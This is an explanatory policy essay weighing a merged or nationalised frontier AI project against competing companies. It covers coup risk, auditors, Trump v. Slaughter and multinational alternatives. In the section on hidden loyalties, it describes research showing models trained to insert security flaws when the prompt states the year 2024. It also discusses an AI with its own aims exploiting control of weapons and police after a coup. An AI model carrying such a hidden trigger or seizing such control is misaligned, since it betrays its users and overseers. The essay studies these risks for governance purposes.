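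Most of the other features don't depend on a merger. A company could already give its staff the right to halt a training run, and Congress could require safety cases and an independent board at every developer. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop some work without a government order, though stopping for months while its rivals continue may be harder. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

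Whoever has the power to stop AI self-improvement also needs to know how fast it is going. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition gives each company a reason to hide the data that would show whether self-improvement was getting out of control. A single project would have no domestic rival to hide the data from, though it would still want to keep it from China. Congress could also get the data without taking over anything, and Mowshowitz urges it to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

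## Authoritarian control and the abuse of a single project

Whoever can stop a single project's research by reassigning its chips can also choose what those chips are used for instead. A president, a general or the project's own director might use them to take power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar called this an AI-enabled coup. They described three routes: replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, building models with hidden loyalties, and denying everyone else access to the strongest systems. Making AI perfectly obedient would not help, because the danger comes from the person giving the orders.

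### Rulers who need fewer people

Soldiers, police and officials limit what a ruler can do because they sometimes refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within hours 190 members had entered and voted unanimously to end martial law. Drones that followed orders exactly would probably have kept them out. Quieter kinds of abuse also need people. Reading the messages of millions of citizens takes a large staff, some of whom may leak or resign, but AI could do most of the work under a few managers.

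State ownership makes this sort of replacement easiest, because the state already has an army and would no longer need a supplier's consent. When Anthropic kept its ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, the dispute went to two courts. If the state had owned the company, the defence secretary could have settled it with an instruction the public might never have heard about. A private company's refusal is a weak check, since the government can buy from a rival with fewer scruples, but it makes the request public.

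A private owner can also replace employees who might object to a plan, but has no army, so to seize a country the owner would first have to get the company's systems into the armed forces or the government. Forced sharing of weights would help any government that received them, because that government could retrain the model to remove its refusals without asking the developer.

### Models with hidden loyalties

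A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has trained it to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. Such a model could pass every test, go into military equipment and government offices, and then act for that person or group when it receives a signal. There is no sign that anyone has done this with a frontier model, but in 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that models can be trained to misbehave on a signal. Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

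A founder could plant a secret loyalty in a company's model, and a political appointee or foreign spy could plant one in a state project's model. Ownership therefore matters less to this risk than the number of separately trained models. In their note for Forethought on merging Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project could hide a loyalty more easily because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose it. But with four developers, there are also four organisations where a conspirator might work.

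A rough calculation shows how far rival developers would have to reduce a conspirator's chance of success. If a single project has a 5 per cent chance of containing a conspirator, who then has a 50 per cent chance of success, the overall risk is 2.5 per cent. If each of four developers also has a 5 per cent chance of containing one, the four are safer only if each conspirator's chance of success is below about 13 per cent. That seems achievable, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would affect only the systems that use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a government can't do after merging them.

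The effect of forced sharing depends on what developers share. Companies that receive weights can search them for hidden loyalties, but if the model has one, they will all be running the same compromised model until somebody finds it. Companies that receive only methods train their own models, so they would inherit a loyalty only if it came with shared code or data.

### Keeping the best model

A small group with sole use of a model far ahead of all others could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and write propaganda. Companies already use their best models internally before releasing them, but competition limits how long they can wait, because customers go to whichever rival releases first. A single project would not face that pressure, and the White House, which already clears early users of new models, could keep the best model for its own staff.

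Forced sharing is the most direct remedy for exclusive access. It would stop a small group from having an ability that nobody else understood, but someone with 1,000 times as many chips as a rival could still run about 1,000 times as many copies of the same model.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging the Western projects is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have the resources of all the companies it replaced, and few people outside it would have both the knowledge and the motive to expose misconduct. If its models served their makers' interests at the expense of everyone else's, customers could not switch to a competitor.

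The public would also have worse access to AI. Companies that compete sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while a monopoly can hold back its best systems. Davidson and Hadshar are thinking of future systems much more powerful than today's chatbots. People, companies and small countries without access to them would lose influence over their own affairs.

A merger would also bring the project closer to the government. A president can pay much more attention to one project than to four. The project would gain access to state resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This would make a coup easier and, at worst, could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died without a strong successor or because soldiers changed sides, and AI could make both less likely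 to end a regime. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in the future, and societies would have less chance to try different ways of living.

The size of this danger depends partly on how concentrated power would become without a merger. Davidson and Hadshar dispute the view that high training costs will leave only one frontier AI project anyway. They argue that two projects can divide the market and both cover their costs if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. Self-improving AI could still give one company a lead that its rivals can't close, but a government could make that company accept outside oversight and sell others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. A government can also work closely with developers through contracts without merging them.

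A careful government could give a single project some of the features of a competitive market. Davidson and Hadshar's main objection is that only policy would keep these features in place, whereas companies in a market need them to survive. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to a rival, but a monopoly that dropped its own rules might lose nothing. They have seen no plan that comes close to preventing a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

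They hold this view tentatively and call the overall effect "very unclear". They think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They would change their minds if separate companies proved impossible to secure, if regulation could not restrain the race between them, if China could not speed up in response to a merger, or if somebody designed a project that could resist abuse.

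They also accept that AI taking over, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, might matter more than concentrated power. They doubt this but have not modelled the trade-off, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Whether a merger is worthwhile depends heavily on that figure. Suppose a merger would prevent a quarter of the risk of an AI takeover but add four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The merger does more harm than good if the takeover risk is 8 per cent, because it removes only two points of that risk, but it is well worth having at 40 per cent, where it removes ten. The break-even point is 16 per cent, or lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than dictatorship.

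The same comparison applies to weapons. If published models let any small group make a pandemic virus, a project that withheld its models might save more lives than it endangered. If defences kept pace with attacks, there would be much less reason to accept the political danger.

The calculation treats a coup and an AI takeover as separate risks, but a coup could lead to a takeover. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to give the AI control of weapons and police, with few people left to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, it would then have an excellent opportunity to pursue them. Part of the danger of concentrated power is therefore that people could lose control of AI, which strengthens Davidson and Hadshar's case even for readers who worry mainly about an AI takeover.

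### Officials or owners

Opponents and supporters of nationalisation both fear that a few people will have too much power, but they have different people in mind. Sacks warned about corporate and government power merging, and Somin calls Sanders's plan dangerous as well as unconstitutional. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, says the history of government control over important technologies shows that such control endangers speech and freedom in general. He sees little difference between full ownership and a minority stake, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

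Sanders and Ackerman fear the present owners. In the U.S. Senate summary of his bill, Sanders calculates that the eight richest Americans, whom he calls AI oligarchs, have more wealth than the bottom 59 per cent of households. "The public has got to have a significant seat at the table," he said in an interview that Newsday published. Thierer's taxes might reduce the owners' wealth but would leave the same people in charge of the models.

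Many of the warnings about a company founder controlling frontier AI also apply to a president, and vice versa. Either can keep a model's abilities secret, replace employees who object, and order engineers to plant a hidden loyalty. Neither has to ask the public before a training run. Each may also sincerely believe that nobody else can safely hold the technology, which makes it easier to justify keeping it.

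Government and company control also differ in important ways. Voters can dismiss a government, while nobody outside a company can dismiss a founder who holds most of the votes. But a government, unlike a company, can imprison people. Customers can also leave a company, but they have to deal with their tax office and police whatever AI those use. Elections are the best argument for public control, but a successful coup would disable them first.

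Mutual dependence between the government and a few favoured companies may be the most dangerous arrangement, and both camps oppose it. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, borrows the economist Luigi Zingales's term "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use market power to gain political power, which then brings them more market power. He notes that the White House has so far been hardest on Anthropic, but might later do unusual favours for Anthropic or one of its competitors. Sanders's bill would not clearly prevent this, because today's owners and the president's nominees would each hold half the votes and could either restrain each other or strike a bargain.

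### Commissioners the president can dismiss

The main protection against political control in Sanders's bill is that the president can't dismiss the fund's seven commissioners without good cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court undermined this protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six of the nine justices held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way, and they overruled a 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies had relied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of agencies have similar protections, often in the same words as Sanders's bill, and these now look precarious.

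The ruling covers agencies that exercise executive power. The Court did not fully define that power, but said it includes carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Sanders could argue that his commission would vote its shares as any owner does, without issuing regulations, judging cases or taking anyone to court. He could also point to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the president's power to dismiss one of the bank's governors, on the same day. The Court left the governors' protection from dismissal in place because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

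An even older precedent might help him. Before the ruling, the lawyers' group LDAD (2025) told the Court that the first Congresses had set up independent commissions to settle the states' Revolutionary War debts and to run a fund for paying off the national debt. A commission that manages a public fund is more like these than like the Federal Trade Commission.

A president would probably still win. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use shares that private companies had to hand over to make them serve goals chosen by Congress. The exception for old institutions also looks narrow. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) concludes that the president must now control all executive power except where Congress limited that control early enough in American history. Congress has never created a commission that votes shares in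 every large company in an industry.

Even commissioners with a good legal claim to their posts might be out of office during the decisive months. Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner in the case, but the Supreme Court let President Trump keep her out while it considered the matter.

The bill's other protections (the congressional lists, Senate confirmation and the limit of four seats for any party) restrict only whom the president can appoint and don't protect commissioners already in office. The bill also sets no minimum number of members who must be present for a decision. A president could therefore dismiss the three members from other parties and let the remaining four, who would know that they could also be dismissed, vote half the shares in every large AI company.

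The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorums and supermajorities to limit presidential influence over agencies like this. If the commission needed five votes to act, the president's party couldn't act alone. If the president dismissed three members, the commission couldn't act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But it also couldn't stop a dangerous training run during that time, so a president could free a friendly company from supervision by dismissing three people. Congress might do better to give each state some of the shares to vote, because a president can't dismiss governors, though 50 shareholders would find it hard to agree.

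The ruling would also weaken the civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a centralised project, and perhaps the job protection of the project's employees. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the Court's language was broad enough to give the president direct control over almost all federal staff, though other precedents still protect them. If courts read the ruling that way, an engineer who halted a training run at a state project could be fired the same day. A contractor's employees would be somewhat safer, because the president is not their employer.

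### Congress and the power of the purse

Congress could supervise a public project through hearings, subpoenas and, above all, its budget. How easily Congress could stop the project would depend on whether funding continues without its approval. If the project needs new money every year, either house can cut it off by refusing to approve any. If the project has permanent funding or is funded by its customers, Congress has to pass a law to stop it, and the president can veto that law unless two thirds of both houses vote to override. Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress might similarly need a veto-proof majority to take back power from the agencies.

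The U.S. Senate bill would pay the running costs of Sanders's commission out of the fund, so the commission would not depend on Congress for an annual budget. That would make it harder for Congress to weaken the commission by withholding money, but also harder to restrain it if a president had taken control of it.

Secrecy also weakens congressional oversight. A US president can limit the initial briefing on a covert intelligence operation to eight members of Congress, and a military AI project might get similar treatment. Members of the oversight committee would also depend on the project's staff to tell them what its models could do, and staff with the world's best hacking model could use it to read the members' email.

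### Auditors who need permission

Wilf-Townsend thinks *Slaughter* has ruled out an independent federal agency for AI, and that outside auditors could provide some of the independence such an agency would have had. A president could not dismiss the head of a private auditing firm at will, and if the firm had a licence or contract for several years, the government might need a formal process to end it. Auditors could also tell the public whether an official claim about a dangerous model was plausible. He doesn't expect them to replace the government's own national security reviews, and he thinks complete independence from elected officials would be a mistake.

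Auditors can fail even without interference from a president. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and others in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically underreported it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Under the White House Accord, the AI companies are to hire their own auditors, which is closer to Gujarat's original system than to the reformed one.

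In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers. A president can't repeal a state law, so the requirement is harder to remove than a federal rule, although Congress could override it. But states generally can't regulate the federal government. If Washington took over the companies and ran them as a federal project, the Illinois audits would probably no longer apply, even if nobody had voted to repeal the law.

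Auditors of a secret project would also need security clearances. The executive branch can grant and withdraw these, and courts rarely review its reasons. A president who could not dismiss an auditor could still end the auditor's access by having the clearance withdrawn. A clearance board answerable to Congress would help, if courts allowed it.

### One project, many sellers

A government could also split the work between a single project and private companies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the project carry out only the main training run and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Congress could forbid the project to make a profit, buy advertising, lobby, or invest in media companies. These measures would give the public better access to AI and make it harder for the project to gain influence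 outside its field.

The project's control over the companies depends largely on what they receive. If they use the model on the project's computers, the project can cut them off immediately. If they hold the weights, they can keep selling the current model whatever the project does, but the project can refuse to give them the next one and would soon be the only source of leading models again.

The companies would have a strong commercial reason to defend the arrangement, and they would have lawyers, customers and allies in Congress to help them. That makes it more durable than a rule defended only by a few officials. But the project could favour some companies over others, and a director who gave new models early to compliant companies could turn most of the sellers into supporters. An equal-access rule could prevent this only if someone outside the project enforced it, so this safeguard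 depends on the others.

### Several governments in charge

The safeguards discussed so far all operate inside one country, where a sufficiently powerful president might overcome all of them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity that can't stay at the frontier on their own. The United States and China would not be members. The partners would pool chips, researchers and data, work at a few main sites, and divide the costs and benefits. This partnership would add a competitor, whereas Belfield's American-led one might leave only one frontier project.

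The blueprint makes a good argument, though only in a note, that a single state faces few internal obstacles to keeping AI from others. In an international project, members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it from everybody else, and they might refuse to help one member's leader abuse it. The blueprint is less reassuring about how members would refuse. It proposes quick decisions and considerable freedom for the project's managers, to avoid the slow search for consensus that has hampered earlier international projects, but that search also gives small members a chance to object.

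The plan's main difficulty is scale. By the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, around 7 per cent of the American total. It projected that a leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028, but Colossus 2 has probably cost more than that already. According to the blueprint, clever methods can partly make up for fewer chips, and the European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each. Most of those chips would be American, however, so the US government could weaken the partnership by refusing to sell it the next generation, even without a vote in it.

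Members would also have to decide who held the weights. If each government had a copy, no partner could cut off the others, but a prime minister could use the national copy against political opponents at home. If the model ran only at shared sites, the partners could deny that prime minister access, but the country hosting the main site could seize it. Splitting the chips among several countries would reduce that danger, with some loss of speed.

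Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is one of the precedents the blueprint mentions and a possible model for a project that includes the United States. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and an American company, Comsat, began with a share of about 61 per cent and managed the system. The other members later negotiated a smaller American share and an end to Comsat's management, under agreements that took effect in 1973. They had some leverage because an international call needs a ground station at both ends. An American AI project would not need foreign partners in the same way. Those partners could insist on their votes only while the project depended on something they controlled, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips or a large share of its computing capacity.
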